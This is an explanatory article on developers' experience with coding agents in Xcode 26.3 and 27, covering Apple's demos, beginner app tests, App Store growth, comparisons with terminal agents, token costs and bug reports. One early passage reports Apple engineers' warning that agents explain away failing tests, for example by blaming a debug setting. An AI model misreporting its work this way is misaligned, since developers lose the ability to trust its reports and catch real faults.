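# Developers' experience with coding agents in Xcode 26.3

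## What coding agents can do inside Xcode

Xcode is Apple's program for writing, building and testing apps for the iPhone, the Mac and its other devices. Since February 2026, developers have been able to run coding agents in Xcode, starting with Anthropic's Claude Agent and OpenAI's Codex. A coding agent is an AI model in a program that lets it read and change files, run tools, see the results and keep working until it finishes a task. Developers have used these agents to start new apps, convert old ones and extend apps already on sale. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works comes from individual developers writing about their own projects, and most of the rest comes from Apple.

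An Xcode project consists of source files, mostly in Apple's programming language Swift, plus images, settings and a record of which files make up the app. When the developer starts a build, Xcode translates the source into a program that the device can run. If the code breaks the rules of the language, the build stops and Xcode lists the errors. An app that builds can still look or behave wrong, so Xcode also offers previews and simulators for checking it. A preview is a picture of one screen or component, rendered without running the whole app. A simulator runs the app on the Mac as if it were on an iPhone or another device, so the developer can tap through it and check, for example, whether a button leads to the right screen.

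### From single answers to a loop

Xcode 16, from 2024, had a model that predicted the code a developer was about to write. Xcode 26, which Apple presented in June 2025, added an assistant that takes written requests. Apple's *Xcode updates* describes it as a coding assistant that can explain, write and fix Swift code. The developer typed a request, or clicked a button next to an error, and received an explanation or a piece of code. The developer then had to build the app, read the errors and ask for a correction. According to Engadget's *Apple just made Xcode better for vibe coding*, the earlier Xcode 26 releases also limited how much of the developer's environment the models could see.

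This older mode is still available as chat, and it can also edit files. According to Apple's current manual, *Writing code with intelligence in Xcode*, the developer chooses whether Xcode applies a chat model's changes directly or shows them as proposals. Anton Gubarenko's *WWDC26* (2026) contains notes from a question-and-answer session with Apple engineers at the company's June conference. According to the engineers, chat has a small set of tools and suits short exchanges, while an agent can also use the command line and many more of Xcode's functions, and can plan, build, test and make corrections for much longer before handing the work back.

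Coding agents work in a fairly simple loop. The program around the model sends it the developer's request and a description of each available tool. The model replies with either text for the developer or a call to a tool, such as one that reads a file or builds the app. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without calling a tool. Developers no longer have to copy build errors to the assistant by hand, because the model receives them directly and usually tries to fix them with its next call.

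The agent's loop stops when the model's output treats the work as finished, though it may not be. The engineers in Gubarenko's notes warned of agents that explain away a failing test, for example by blaming a debug setting. They advised developers not to accept an excuse from an agent that they would not accept from a coworker.

### Apple's demonstration: weather for Landmarks

In Apple's four-minute video *Meet agentic coding in Xcode* (2026), Ken Orr, who leads the Xcode team, walks through one complete task. He wants to show the current weather at each landmark in Landmarks, an Apple sample app for exploring national parks, mountain ranges and similar places. He opens Xcode 26.3, picks Claude Agent and asks in a single prompt for weather data from WeatherKit, Apple's weather service for apps, and a seven-day forecast in Liquid Glass, the visual style of Apple's recent systems. The agent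 then works through the following steps.

1. It looks at the project's files and structure to find where the changes belong.
2. It searches Apple's documentation for Liquid Glass, because the prompt mentions it. Xcode has a tool for this, which returns code snippets and samples.
3. It adds an entitlement, an entry in the project that allows the app to use WeatherKit.
4. It writes a class that fetches the weather, a view for the current conditions and an overlay for the forecast.
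5. It builds the project, and the build fails. The agent calls the tool that lists build errors and corrects its code.
6. It finishes with a summary of all the changes.

The search in step 2 is important because a model's training data ends at a certain date, so it may include nothing about Apple's newest frameworks, or only outdated information. Orr would also have had to handle the entitlement if the model had only written Swift code.

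Apple says the agent created three files with more than 400 lines of code "in just minutes". Orr estimates that the work would have taken him hours, and he calls the result a first draft, ready to review and refine. In the video, he opens the new screens and likes what he sees, but he does not go through the code or give the exact time or the number of errors. Apple also chose the app, the task and the recording. The video shows the order of the steps, but not how often an agent would complete them in an older, messier project.

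According to Apple's *Xcode 26.3 unlocks the power of agentic coding* (2026), the announcement of 3 February, agents can check their work visually by capturing previews, but Orr doesn't mention this in the video either. Apple demonstrated it four months later in *Xcode, agents, and you*, a conference session on Xcode 27, the next major version. In the session, two members of the Xcode team, Maxwell and Devin, extend an app that records their gym workouts. Maxwell asks for a new tab with training statistics and, in the same prompt, for a preview of it. He first uses plan mode, in which the agent proposes an approach without changing any code. Once he has approved the plan, the agent edits the files, builds the app, fixes the errors it runs into and renders the preview. Devin later draws a chart by hand on an iPad and sends the sketch to the agent, which renders a preview as it works to check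 its chart against the drawing.

An app can build without errors even if a chart is misplaced and the wrong color, so the model needs an image of the screen to find and correct these mistakes.

Maxwell also asks for tests of the changes to the app's data models. The agent writes twelve, all of which pass, and he concludes that the new tab is reliable. This seems generous, since the same agent wrote both the code and the tests, and a misunderstanding could easily affect both.

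### Inside the sidebar or outside Xcode

In these demonstrations, the agent uses Xcode's tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents find and call tools in other programs. Xcode's tools include ones for building, testing, rendering previews and searching documentation. Because the standard is open, Apple does not have to write a separate connection for every agent.

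A built-in agent runs from Xcode's sidebar. According to Apple's *Setting up coding intelligence*, it has Xcode's capabilities automatically once the developer has installed it and signed in. Xcode keeps a transcript of the conversation, where the developer can click a file name to open the file and see the changes. In Xcode 27, the transcript has moved from the sidebar to the editing area, next to the changed files and the screenshots, as shown in Apple's *What’s new in Xcode 27*.

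Michael Tsai's (2026) blog post *Xcode 26.3* collects developers' reactions, including a complaint from Gui Rambo, who had spent several hours with the agents in the first test version. Rambo found that they sometimes ran terminal commands for jobs that Xcode's tools could do, even for reading a file. Telling them to use Xcode usually helped.

An outside agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the command-line version of Codex or the code editor Cursor, runs in a terminal or in another app. These agents can edit a project's files without any help from Apple, and developers used them that way before Xcode 26.3. In *Using Xcode MCP with Claude Code*, Daniel Saidi (2026) writes that Claude Code was good at reading and editing his Swift files but had no information about the project's structure, its targets (the separate products, such as an app and its tests, that Xcode builds from one project)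 or its build errors. Developers had to paste the errors from Xcode into the agent.

Outside agents can use Xcode's tools through mcpbridge, a command-line program that comes with Xcode 26.3 and communicates over MCP. It passes the agent's requests to Xcode and returns the results. Cursor tells developers in its setup guide to open the project in Xcode and allow outside agents in the settings. Xcode then asks for permission to connect. Because mcpbridge waits for Xcode to respond, an apparent timeout often means only that a large project is still building.

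Whether it is better to work with an agent in Xcode or in a terminal depends partly on taste. In Gubarenko's notes, someone asked Apple engineers what a developer misses by using Claude Code in a terminal and barely opening Xcode. They pointed to Xcode's interface, with its previews, build results and side-by-side comparisons of old and new code, and to Apple's own tools and guidance. The engineers are not neutral, and an outside agent can get many of those tools through mcpbridge.

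Since June 2026, Xcode has also supported the Agent Client Protocol, which lets developers add other agents to Xcode's assistant, including agents that use a model running on the developer's Mac. Despite the similar name, it is separate from MCP, which lets agents use Xcode's tools.

### Instruction files and skills

An agent that opens an unfamiliar project has to search and read before it can do anything useful. In the workout demonstration, Maxwell has the agent save its findings as two documents in the project so that later conversations can start from them. Developers also provide context through an instruction file, a text file in the project that describes its rules and structure and is usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The file can also set out how the agent should report, and the Apple engineers suggested having the agent explain every change in the developer's preferred format.

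A skill is a folder of written guidance on one kind of task, which an agent loads when needed. The Swift developer Antoine van der Lee started using skills because the AGENTS file for one of his projects had filled up with sections that were useful in all of them, on general subjects such as SwiftUI, Apple's newer framework for building interfaces. He now puts general knowledge into skills and keeps the file for what is particular to the project. Android Developers' *Extend Agent Mode with skills*, a guide to Google's own programming tool, adds that skills avoid cluttering the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, because they load only on demand.

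Xcode also comes with its own skills. According to Apple's *Extending and customizing agents*, a request to translate an app starts a localization procedure, and developers can run a skill by typing a slash and its name, such as "/plan" for plan mode.

### Versions from February to December 2026

Apple usually presents new developer tools at its conference in June, so several commentators were surprised that it did not wait. The blogger John Gruber, whom Tsai quotes, found the timing more interesting than the news. Jason Anthony Guy presumed that Apple wanted some of the excitement around rival tools such as Cursor.

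The agents' abilities changed several times over the year, so the version behind any developer's report matters.

- 3 February: Apple announced Xcode 26.3 and gave members of its developer program a release candidate, a build that becomes the final version unless testers find faults in it.
- 20 February: Tsai noted a second release candidate. Comparing the release notes, he found a new passage on permissions for outside agents. The developer Steve Troughton-Smith found a newer Codex in it, which could use the model gpt-5.3-codex; the first candidate had stopped at gpt-5.2-codex.
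- 26 February: Apple released the final version, as MacRumors' *Apple Releases Xcode 26.3 With Support for AI Agents* reported that day.
- May: Xcode 26.5 brought two changes for agents, which 9to5Mac (2026) quotes from Apple's release notes. Developers can queue a message while the agent is still busy, and agents can ask clarifying questions. Not everyone was keen to install it. Tsai (2026) quotes Matt Massicotte, who was telling people to avoid this version because of a serious compiler bug.
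- 8 June: Apple (2026) announced Xcode 27 and released a first test version. Its agents can operate an app in the simulator, an ability absent from Apple's list in February. Developers can also install plug-ins with further skills and tools.
- 25 June: Xcode 26.6 added Google's Gemini as a third built-in agent, along with support for the Agent Client Protocol. Zac Hall (2026), in *Apple adds Google Gemini coding assistant in Xcode 26.6 update*, points out that testers of Xcode 27 had had Gemini since 10 June.
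- Mid-September: Apple released Xcode 27, which Tsai (2026), in *Xcode 27*, covered on 15 September. It runs only on Macs with Apple's own chips and needs macOS 26.6 or later. In early December it was still the current major version.

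## A beginner's first iPhone app: AppleInsider's test

In February 2026, a writer for AppleInsider, a news site about Apple's products, tried the release candidate of Xcode 26.3 by making an iPhone app from an empty project. The writer had some experience with C#, the scripting language for the Unity game engine, but had never made a native app in Swift. The writer set out to act as a complete newcomer but wasn't quite one, having already run a Unity project on an iPad and used ChatGPT in Xcode to edit code one page at a time.

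### A timer in two minutes

The app was a Pomodoro timer, which divides work into fixed blocks, usually 25 minutes long, with short breaks between them. The writer guessed that a beginner would need a few hours to make one.

After naming a blank project, the writer opened the Intelligence page in Xcode's settings and did not change the option that lets agents run shell commands without asking. The writer chose Codex because they already paid for an OpenAI subscription. Xcode warned that Codex was third-party software and could access a great deal on the Mac. The writer agreed quickly, partly from habit, having accepted similar terms for ChatGPT. A real beginner would probably do the same, so the warning may not offer much protection.

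The prompt, a greeting and three sentences, asked for a simple Pomodoro timer for the iPhone, with adjustable blocks of time and alerts for when to stop and restart work. The writer expected questions, but Codex began adding code to the project. It suggested two additions along the way, and the writer accepted both without recording what they were. Just under two minutes after the prompt, the timer was running in the simulator.

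The app had a settings screen with the length of work periods and breaks, the number of work sessions, and a switch for alerts. The prompt had mentioned the adjustable times, but not the number of sessions or the switch. Pomodoro timers are common, so the model's training data probably includes code for many of them, which would help it fill in what a short prompt leaves out.

A few clicks later, the app was on the writer's iPhone, where it "worked perfectly". The writer had already registered the phone for development, which a newcomer would still have to do. The writer also asked how to get the app onto TestFlight, Apple's service for sending test versions to other people. Codex gave instructions and suggested more changes, such as screens introducing new users to notifications. The writer doesn't report going any further.

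A trial this short can easily miss a fault in a timer. The iPhone normally suspends an app soon after the user locks the screen, so the app has to schedule its alert with the system in advance. A timer that only counts down while the app is open looks fine for a minute or two, but it won't sound its alert at the end of a work session if the phone is locked. The writer doesn't mention waiting through a session with the phone locked.

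Mahmoud Itani's first attempt, described in an article that longform.social reposted, went less smoothly. Itani had Codex make a simple imitation of the game Flappy Bird in Xcode, and the first build failed because of an error in the generated code. Without trying to understand the error, Itani clicked it and then the button for generating a fix, and Codex corrected the code within seconds. The game then ran on Itani's iPhone, but only through Xcode's previews, which work there only while the developer is viewing or editing the project. It is encouraging for a beginner that Itani could get past the error without reading any code, but it also means that Itani would have had little to fall back on if the fix had failed.

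### A sewing-pattern app in two days

In the same week or so, a developer writing for ZDNET used the test version of Xcode 26.3 to build a more ambitious app, which manages a collection of sewing patterns. It took under two days, but according to Trend Hunter's *Apple Xcode 26.3 Enables Voice-Driven, Agentic App Building* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the ZDNET article, the developer started from an existing app for managing filament, the plastic thread used in 3D printers. Both apps track a collection of physical things, so much of the structure could stay.

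Most of the new features handled photographs. A user takes a picture of a pattern's envelope, and the app straightens and crops it, reads the maker's name and the pattern number, and makes the text searchable. Barcode digits interfered, so the developer had to get the app to ignore them. Xcode's assistant looked up Apple's documentation for the newer machine-learning functions. The developer dictated most of the prompts with Wispr Flow, a voice program.

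The figures come from another summary, *I built an iOS app in just two days thanks to AI*, on the investment site Allmind. The finished project had 116 files and 32,381 lines of code, after 52,947 insertions and 10,626 deletions. These numbers don't quite fit together, because the insertions minus the deletions come to 42,321 lines, more than the reported total even before counting the code the app started from. Perhaps the insertions include documentation or other files that the total leaves out. Line counts are also a poor measure of how much useful work the agent did.

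Work also stopped for 3 hours and 19 minutes during the two days. The developer had several agents working in parallel, and some got stuck in the background while still using up tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure and bill usage. The developer then temporarily banned background tasks in the agents' instructions. A beginner might not have noticed the problem until the token allowance ran out.

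### What a quick test leaves out

AppleInsider's result is good evidence that someone who can describe a simple, common kind of app can get a working version without writing Swift. It was one run, so it can't show how often this succeeds. The hard parts of app development also mostly come after the first working version.

Maintenance is one of them. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Show Is Happening Right Now and Nothing Works*, describes an app for concertgoers that displayed the current song on the iPhone's lock screen. The display started when users tapped a button to say whether they were attending or watching from home, and it had worked for weeks, across about 20 shows. Claude then added a feature that saved home viewers the tap by marking them automatically. The feature passed its tests in the afternoon, and Meiklejohn put it into service a few hours before a show. But without the tap, the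 display didn't start, and it failed during the concert. The change was on the server, so a successful build or a correct preview in Xcode would not have revealed the problem, and someone had to remember that the tap also started the display.

Unusual requirements are another difficulty, even for a timer. In *Two AI Agents Told Me My App Was Impossible. One Shipped It*, Richard Andrews describes asking ChatGPT in December 2025, before Xcode had agents, how an iPhone app could block other apps once a timer ran out. ChatGPT answered that Apple's Screen Time functions did not support this, and Claude and Cursor's assistant gave the same answer. A beginner would have had no particular reason to doubt three matching answers, but four months later Andrews had an app on the App Store that does it. Andrews sells that app and has an interest in a good story, but the app's existence is easy to check.

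A Pomodoro timer raises few security issues because it needs no accounts, server or payments, so AppleInsider's test doesn't show whether Codex would store a password safely. The test also began with an empty project, so Codex did not have to work with years of old code or avoid breaking features that customers relied on. The sewing app is closer to ordinary development in this respect, but it had not gone on sale and had no customers yet.

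### The predicted flood

AppleInsider's writer expected "a deluge of simple and very similar apps" to reach Apple's reviewers within weeks or months. Commentators often call such apps "vibe-coded", meaning that someone described what they wanted and an AI model wrote the code. The writer thought the deluge might be acceptable if agents also helped experienced developers improve good apps faster.

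Apple's submission figures include updates, repeated attempts and apps it later rejects. It reviewed over 9.1 million submissions in 2025, as SecurityWeek reported, or about 175,000 a week. It rejected over 2 million of them, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). In spring 2026, a spokesperson put the figure at more than 200,000 a week over 12 weeks, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines*. Apple told Mobilegamer.biz that the 12-week average had reached 378,000 a week by October (*App Store review times are being dragged down*, 2026).

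That is more than twice the weekly average for 2025. Part of the increase may be seasonal, because the 12 weeks before the October report included the release of Apple's new systems, when many developers update their apps. Tim Cook's remark at the June conference that there were "well over 1,000 submissions to the App Store every hour" does not necessarily show an increase, because the average for 2025 was already about 1,040 an hour.

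The best figures for new apps alone are estimates by Appfigures and Sensor Tower, two firms that sell data on the app market. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) has yearly counts, and Tech Edition's *App store growth surges as AI tools fuel new wave* has Appfigures' estimate for early 2026. Sensor Tower's numbers are in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* by Sellers (2026), who took them from The New York Times.

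| Period | New apps on the App Store | Change from a year earlier | Estimate by | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 424,000 | – | Appfigures | Appfigures |
| 2024 | 448,000 | +6% | Appfigures | Appfigures |
| 2025 | 557,000 | +24% | Appfigures | Appfigures |
| 2025 | about 600,000 | +30% | Sensor Tower | Sellers |
| January–March 2026 | – | +80% | Appfigures | Tech Edition |
| January–June 2026 | about 560,000 | about +100% | Sensor Tower | Sellers |

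The firms' counts for 2025 differ by about 40,000 apps, though Appfigures published its count on 5 December, before the year ended. Both firms report a rise far larger than that difference.

So AppleInsider was right about the number of apps. It is harder to establish whether they are simple and similar, since neither firm's totals measure this. Downloads provide some indirect evidence. They rose by only 2 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026), so most of the new apps must have found few users or taken them from older apps. Journalists have also noticed the surge. In Six Colors' *Sorry, new developers, it's vibecodetown* (2026), Glenn Fleishman writes that he gets three to five emails a day promoting new apps for Apple devices, while his colleague Jason Snell gets dozens.

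### Xcode's agents or AI coding in general?

The rise in new iPhone apps began too early for Xcode's agents to have started it. In December 2025, two months before the first test version of Xcode 26.3, new iPhone apps were up 60 percent from a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike*, citing an analysis by a16z, an investment firm with stakes in AI coding companies. Appfigures was also crediting AI tools for the growth in 2025 before Apple had announced any agents for Xcode. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* connects the surge with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, but advises readers to take such market estimates "with a large grain of salt".

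Growth sped up after February, and Xcode's agents may well have contributed by making it easier to get started, as AppleInsider's installation shows. But the models also improved during those months, and outside agents such as Claude Code and Cursor could already write iPhone apps. Developers who use outside agents still need Apple's tools to build their apps, so release counts don't distinguish these apps from those made with Xcode's agents. Separating the effects of the two kinds of agent would require data on which one was used for each app, which neither Apple's totals nor the market estimates include.

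Even the link to AI coding in general rests mostly on timing. The explanation is still convincing, because new releases had been falling or nearly flat for several years, and no other obvious change would have doubled them.

### Apple's review becomes stricter

Apple added a rule against copycat apps in November 2025 and rewrote guideline 4.3(b), on spam, in June 2026. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) includes both versions of the guideline. The old version warned developers away from crowded categories such as flashlight and fortune-telling apps. The new one adds several more, including "simple timers", and says Apple will accept new apps in these categories only if they offer "a meaningfully different or improved experience". Apple may also remove existing apps that attract no customers or that their developers neglect. A basic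 Pomodoro timer like AppleInsider's, which took two minutes to make in February, would now have trouble getting into the store.

Apple has also changed its review process. In October, it told Mobilegamer.biz that it was giving priority to updates of existing apps, automating more of the work, and acting against developers who resubmit an app without fixing the problems reviewers found. It said reviews took 1.5 days on average, the same as in the spring, and minor updates took an average of 14 hours.

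Several small and mid-sized game studios gave the site a very different account. One had five apps that had been waiting for over a week, though Google had approved all five for its own store within 24 hours. Others reported waiting several weeks, or getting rejections that looked automated and wrongly labeled their games as copies. The studios stayed anonymous to protect their relations with Apple, so outsiders can't check their claims. Apple and the studios could both be right, because if most submissions are quick updates, the average can stay low while some new apps wait for weeks. One studio with an established game had seen no delay to its updates. First-time developers have only new apps to submit, so the delays are likely to affect them most.

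Tsai quoted the June rule in *Apple Clearing App Store Clutter*, and several commenters objected. One asked who would decide whether a new timer was meaningfully better than the existing ones. Another argued that new developers learn by making basic first apps. A third had made an app in a day as a beginner, mainly as an exercise, and it still had many daily users.

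## Matt Birchler's comparison with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Matt Birchler, who writes the blog Birchtree, compared Xcode's agents with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor on 3 February 2026, the day Apple released the first test version of Xcode 26.3. While any working result is an improvement for someone who has never made an app, developers who already used those tools could judge Xcode's agents against them.

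### Two posts on Birchtree

Birchtree's *Xcode gets agentic coding* is two paragraphs long and gives Birchler's first impressions. The new agent seemed more capable than the assistant Xcode had offered since the previous fall, which had been "far, far, far behind" Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Birchler had used it to make one very simple app "in no time", with sound effects and haptic feedback, but wanted to try it on more serious work before judging how well it handled that. Birchler doubted that Xcode would reach the level of Claude Code, but welcomed better tools for people who don't want to leave Xcode.

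This was not a side-by-side test. Birchler doesn't describe giving Claude Code the same task, or say which agent and model made the app.

Other developers had found the old assistant lacking. Verwer (2025) wrote in *Issue 716* of the newsletter iOS Dev Weekly that the assistant was better than expected but that agents such as Claude Code were a huge step beyond it. Two months later, a developer quoted by Tsai in *What Xcode 26’s AI Chat Integration Is Missing* complained of having to wait for each answer before sending the next request and explain the same coding rules in every conversation. Queued messages and instruction files have since dealt with both complaints.

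Birchler's doubt about Claude Code is harder to assess, because Xcode's Claude Agent is largely the same program. Anthropic says Claude Agent uses "the same underlying harness that powers Claude Code", a harness being the program around a model. So if Claude Agent does worse than Claude Code, the cause is probably an older version, a different model or something in the way Xcode runs it. Birchler doesn't discuss these possibilities in his post.

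In a later Birchtree post, *Two small tips for Apple devs starting agentic coding*, Birchler advises Apple developers to try Claude Code before Xcode's agent, and to use Opus, Anthropic's top line of models at the time, so that they see the state of the art. The other tip is not to judge agentic coding after ten minutes, which Birchler compares to opening Xcode with no experience, trying to write an app for ten minutes and being unimpressed with the result.

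This is sensible advice for a newcomer, but following it means changing the program and possibly the model at the same time. Someone who tries a weaker model in Xcode and then Opus in Claude Code will probably get better code the second time, and may credit Claude Code for the improvement. A fair test would use Opus in both. The warning about ten minutes also applies to the release-day post, though Birchler was open about how little testing he had done for it.

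### Jordan Morgan's three requirements

Jordan Morgan, who writes the blog Swiftjective-C, tried Xcode 26.3 in the same week, mostly with Codex, and wrote about it in *Agentic Coding in Xcode 26.3 with Claude Code and Codex*. Clerk, which sells ready-made sign-in components for apps, sponsored the article. Morgan already enjoyed working with agents in the terminal and would have had no reason to use Xcode if it failed any of three requirements.

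- **Instruction file:** Morgan's AGENTS.md files worked immediately.
- **Skills:** Morgan's skills didn't show up at first. Xcode installs its own copy of Codex with its own folders, so Morgan had to copy the skills there.
- **MCP connections:** Morgan relies on one to Supabase, a database service, to ask questions such as which basketball drills belong to a certain user. Copying the connection into the settings of Xcode's Codex looked easy enough. But Supabase also needs a sign-in from outside the conversation, and Morgan hadn't yet tried that with Xcode.

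Morgan was satisfied that Xcode met all three requirements, which seems a little generous given the untested sign-in.

Morgan liked the interface most. Deleting a long piece of text from a prompt is awkward in a terminal, but in Xcode the developer can select everything with Command-A and delete it, as in any other Mac app. Morgan also preferred the look of Xcode's assistant to that of OpenAI's Codex app, which uses Electron, a framework for making desktop apps with web technology.

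The drawback was that Xcode's Codex was one more installation to maintain, and Morgan now had to make every change to a skill in three places. Morgan had nearly skipped the built-in agent because outside agents could also use Xcode's tools.

Morgan called Xcode "a wonderful place to start" for developers who were late to agents, but Birchler would send the same developers to Claude Code. Birchler wanted them to see the best results available, whereas Morgan was writing about how pleasant Xcode was to use. Neither measured the quality of the code, so their advice conflicts less than it seems to.

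### Model, program, tools and interface

Comparisons like these treat each agent as a whole, though agents have several parts and can share some of them. Claude Agent and Claude Code, for example, have a lot in common.

| Part | Claude Agent in Xcode | Claude Code in a terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Model, which writes the code and chooses the next step | A Claude model | A Claude model |
| Program around the model | Anthropic's harness, in the version installed for Xcode | The same harness, in the version the developer installed |
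| Tools | Xcode's tools and the command line | The command line, plus Xcode's tools if the developer connects mcpbridge |
| Interface | Conversation inside Xcode, with links to files and changes | Text in a terminal window |

It is easy to blame one part of a coding tool for a problem in another. According to Tsai's post, Codex in the first release candidate of Xcode 26.3 was limited to an older model. If a developer had given it the same task as an up-to-date Codex in a terminal, and the terminal version had written better code, the developer might have blamed Apple's integration when the difference came from the model. The newer model in the second release candidate could have changed the result even if the interface had stayed the same.

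Developers didn't have to wait for Apple, though. By 10 February, Jabrayilov (2026) had noted in *Agentic coding in Xcode* that the bundled agents were "a bit outdated" and explained how to replace them.

Google's Gemini later had a similar problem. A developer in Hong Kong, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services, complained in the *Coding intelligence* section of Apple's developer forum that the Xcode 27 betas used an old version of Google's command-line program. It could not call Gemini 3.5 Flash or 3.6 Flash, so the developer had to choose between two older models. According to the post, 3.6 Flash was better at coding than 3.1 Pro and far cheaper.

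The program that calls Xcode's tools can also affect how they seem to work. In *Repeated macOS TCC prompt “Allow cursor-vscode to access Xcode”*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reports that the Mac asked for permission every time Cursor called one of Xcode's tools. With Claude Code, the user had to click "Allow" only once. Someone who had tried only Cursor might have blamed Apple for the repeated prompts.

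### Better SwiftUI, more tokens

A user's post on Apple's forum, *Really happy with Xcode 27 Beta 1 + Claude Agent results*, compares the built-in and outside versions of Claude more directly. In June 2026, the user had Claude Agent review an existing app's SwiftUI code and suggest improvements, particularly to the speed of its screens. The user found it "far more versed" in SwiftUI than Claude Code, even with SwiftUI skills added. Several complex screens became visibly faster. On its first try, the agent also fixed a Liquid Glass tinting problem that the user had failed to solve with Claude Code.

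This is useful evidence because the user had tried both agents on the same bug. If they share a harness, Apple's additions, especially its documentation search and SwiftUI guidance, are a likely explanation for the better result. But the user doesn't name the model used in either attempt, and Anthropic released a much stronger one, Claude Fable 5, the day after the first beta of Xcode 27. The second attempt may also have benefited from what the user had learned in the first, and the user judged the speed only by eye.

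The same user found that Claude Agent used tokens at a "mind boggling speed". It wrote too much about what it was doing, and it used especially many tokens when exploring the app in the simulator.

The agent's loop helps explain the cost, because the model has to process the whole conversation again at every step. If an agent takes 50 steps and the conversation averages 60,000 tokens, the model processes 3 million tokens of input. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) lists Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. At that rate, the input would cost $30, and 500 tokens of output at each step would add only $1.25. AI companies often charge much less for text they have stored from the previous step, so the actual bill could be well below this.

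Exploring an app in the simulator can take many steps, and each may add a picture or description of the screen to the conversation. This probably uses more tokens than the agent's long messages, though those also slightly increase the tokens used in every later step.

Agents run outside Xcode waste tokens in other ways. Jacob's Tech Tavern, a blog on iPhone development, notes that build reports can be very long and recommends xcsift, which shortens them before the agent reads them.

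Developers with a subscription don't pay for each token, but they can use up their allowance, and the cause isn't always obvious. In *Choosing "Default" model in Claude Coding Intelligence Setting in Xcode*, a user describes going through a five-hour allowance on Anthropic's Max 5x plan in two minutes in July. The user had left Claude Agent on "Default" in an Xcode 27 beta, and a setting elsewhere on the Mac set Anthropic's software to use the "best" model, which meant Fable 5.

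The expensive model, Fable, was the more direct cause of the trouble, although it had started after an Xcode update. Xcode's menu made the cause harder to spot because it listed Sonnet and Opus but not Fable. The user asked Apple to add Fable to the menu so that people would know to be careful.

Anthropic's limits also changed during the year. In March, people using Claude Code outside Xcode complained that their allowances ran out too fast, according to MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug* (2026). Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar said the company had tightened its five-hour limits on weekday mornings, Pacific time, and that about 7 percent of users would reach limits they hadn't reached before. So a developer who tried Claude Code in the evening and Xcode the next morning could easily have thought that Xcode used more tokens. In July, according to Android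 Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026), Anthropic included Fable 5 in its Max plans at around half the standard usage limits, while Pro subscribers had to use separate credits.

Xcode 27 doesn't show how much a request is using. In Apple's *Coding Intelligence for Beginners Group Lab*, the June session that Gubarenko summarized, the engineers told developers to get this from the agent with a slash command. They warned that there are often two figures, one for how full the context window is and another for how much the developer has used or spent.

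### What terminal users miss

In the same session, the engineers mentioned previews and build results in their answer to the Claude Code user who barely opened Xcode anymore. One of them also described a terminal as "a lot of text flying by", where the developer has to follow the work in order. In Xcode, the developer can click around in the changes and edit the code while the agent works.

The agent in Xcode also has access to which files are open, what the developer has selected and which scheme (the settings for what Xcode builds and how) is active, so a developer can write "change this" without explaining what "this" is. The engineers also mentioned Instruments, Apple's program for measuring an app's performance, and the Device Hub, which the agent can control.

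A terminal user can make up for the missing selection with a few more words, by naming the file and function. The visual interface is harder to replace, but its value depends on how closely the developer wants to follow the work. The engineers said that developers don't have to choose one or the other, and that the terminal may sometimes be the right choice.

One engineer said that the deciding factor in choosing between agents and models was ultimately "the vibes". Another suggested keeping a personal scorecard of things that matter in a project and that models tend to get wrong, then checking each new model against it. Such a scorecard would also be a good way to compare Xcode with a terminal, provided the developer used the same model in both.

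### Reliability through autumn 2026

A bug report dated 1 November, in the same section of Apple's forum, describes a similar small test. The built-in Codex in Xcode 26.6 failed on every request, even one asking it only to reply "OK". Codex in a terminal answered correctly with the same ChatGPT Pro account and the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol. The user had seen version 0.140.0 in Xcode and had 0.166.0 in the terminal.

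Since the account and the model were the same, the fault was almost certainly in Xcode's copy of Codex or its connection to Xcode. The user suspected the old version was the cause but hadn't confirmed it. Reinstalling both Xcode and its Codex component hadn't helped. Xcode 27 had already been out for six weeks, so the result may not apply to the current version.

One user of the first release of Xcode 27 reported that it crashed every time Claude asked for permission to run a terminal command, and that each restart used a lot of tokens. In the 27.3 beta, another user signed in to the new GitHub Copilot agent but couldn't start a conversation with it.

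Similar reports go back to February. *Xcode 26.3 RC* describes an error from Claude Agent after the user typed "HI", although Claude worked perfectly in the terminal on the same subscription. *Xcode 26.4* reports that tasks became slower and Claude Agent kept getting signed out after the update, though the user had been happy with Xcode 26.3. Codex stopped working in Xcode 26.3 altogether on 8 May, ten weeks after the final release, according to a notice on Apple's forum that told developers to upgrade.

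These posts show that an agent built into Xcode can break while the same company's agent outside Xcode keeps working, so developers who prefer Xcode's sidebar have good reason to keep Claude Code or Codex in the terminal too. The posts can't show how common the failures were, because people whose agents work have little reason to write to a support forum.

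## Converting an old app: Steve Troughton-Smith's experiments

Steve Troughton-Smith, an independent developer who sells apps for Apple devices, started with Codex in Xcode's sidebar and moved to OpenAI's own Codex app within days. He had already used ChatGPT to help convert over 100,000 lines of his own code to Swift. He posted his experiments on Mastodon as he went, then summarized the first month on his blog, High Caffeine Content, in *A Month With OpenAI's Codex* (2026). He used Codex with a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription.

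### A new app and a warning

His first project, in early February 2026, was a timeline app. He had Codex build it with UIKit, Apple's older framework for iPhone interfaces, in which the developer writes step-by-step instructions for creating and updating each part of the screen. He gave Codex his own project template, which treats compiler warnings as errors, and a short file of coding rules, including one against using SwiftUI. Whenever Codex did something he disliked, he added a rule to the file.

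After an hour or two, the app ran on the iPad and the Mac, and it could save its data, print and export to PDF. Troughton-Smith read the code and found it structured much as he would have written it. The work used 7 percent of his Codex limit, which OpenAI had temporarily doubled, so it would normally have used about 14 percent.

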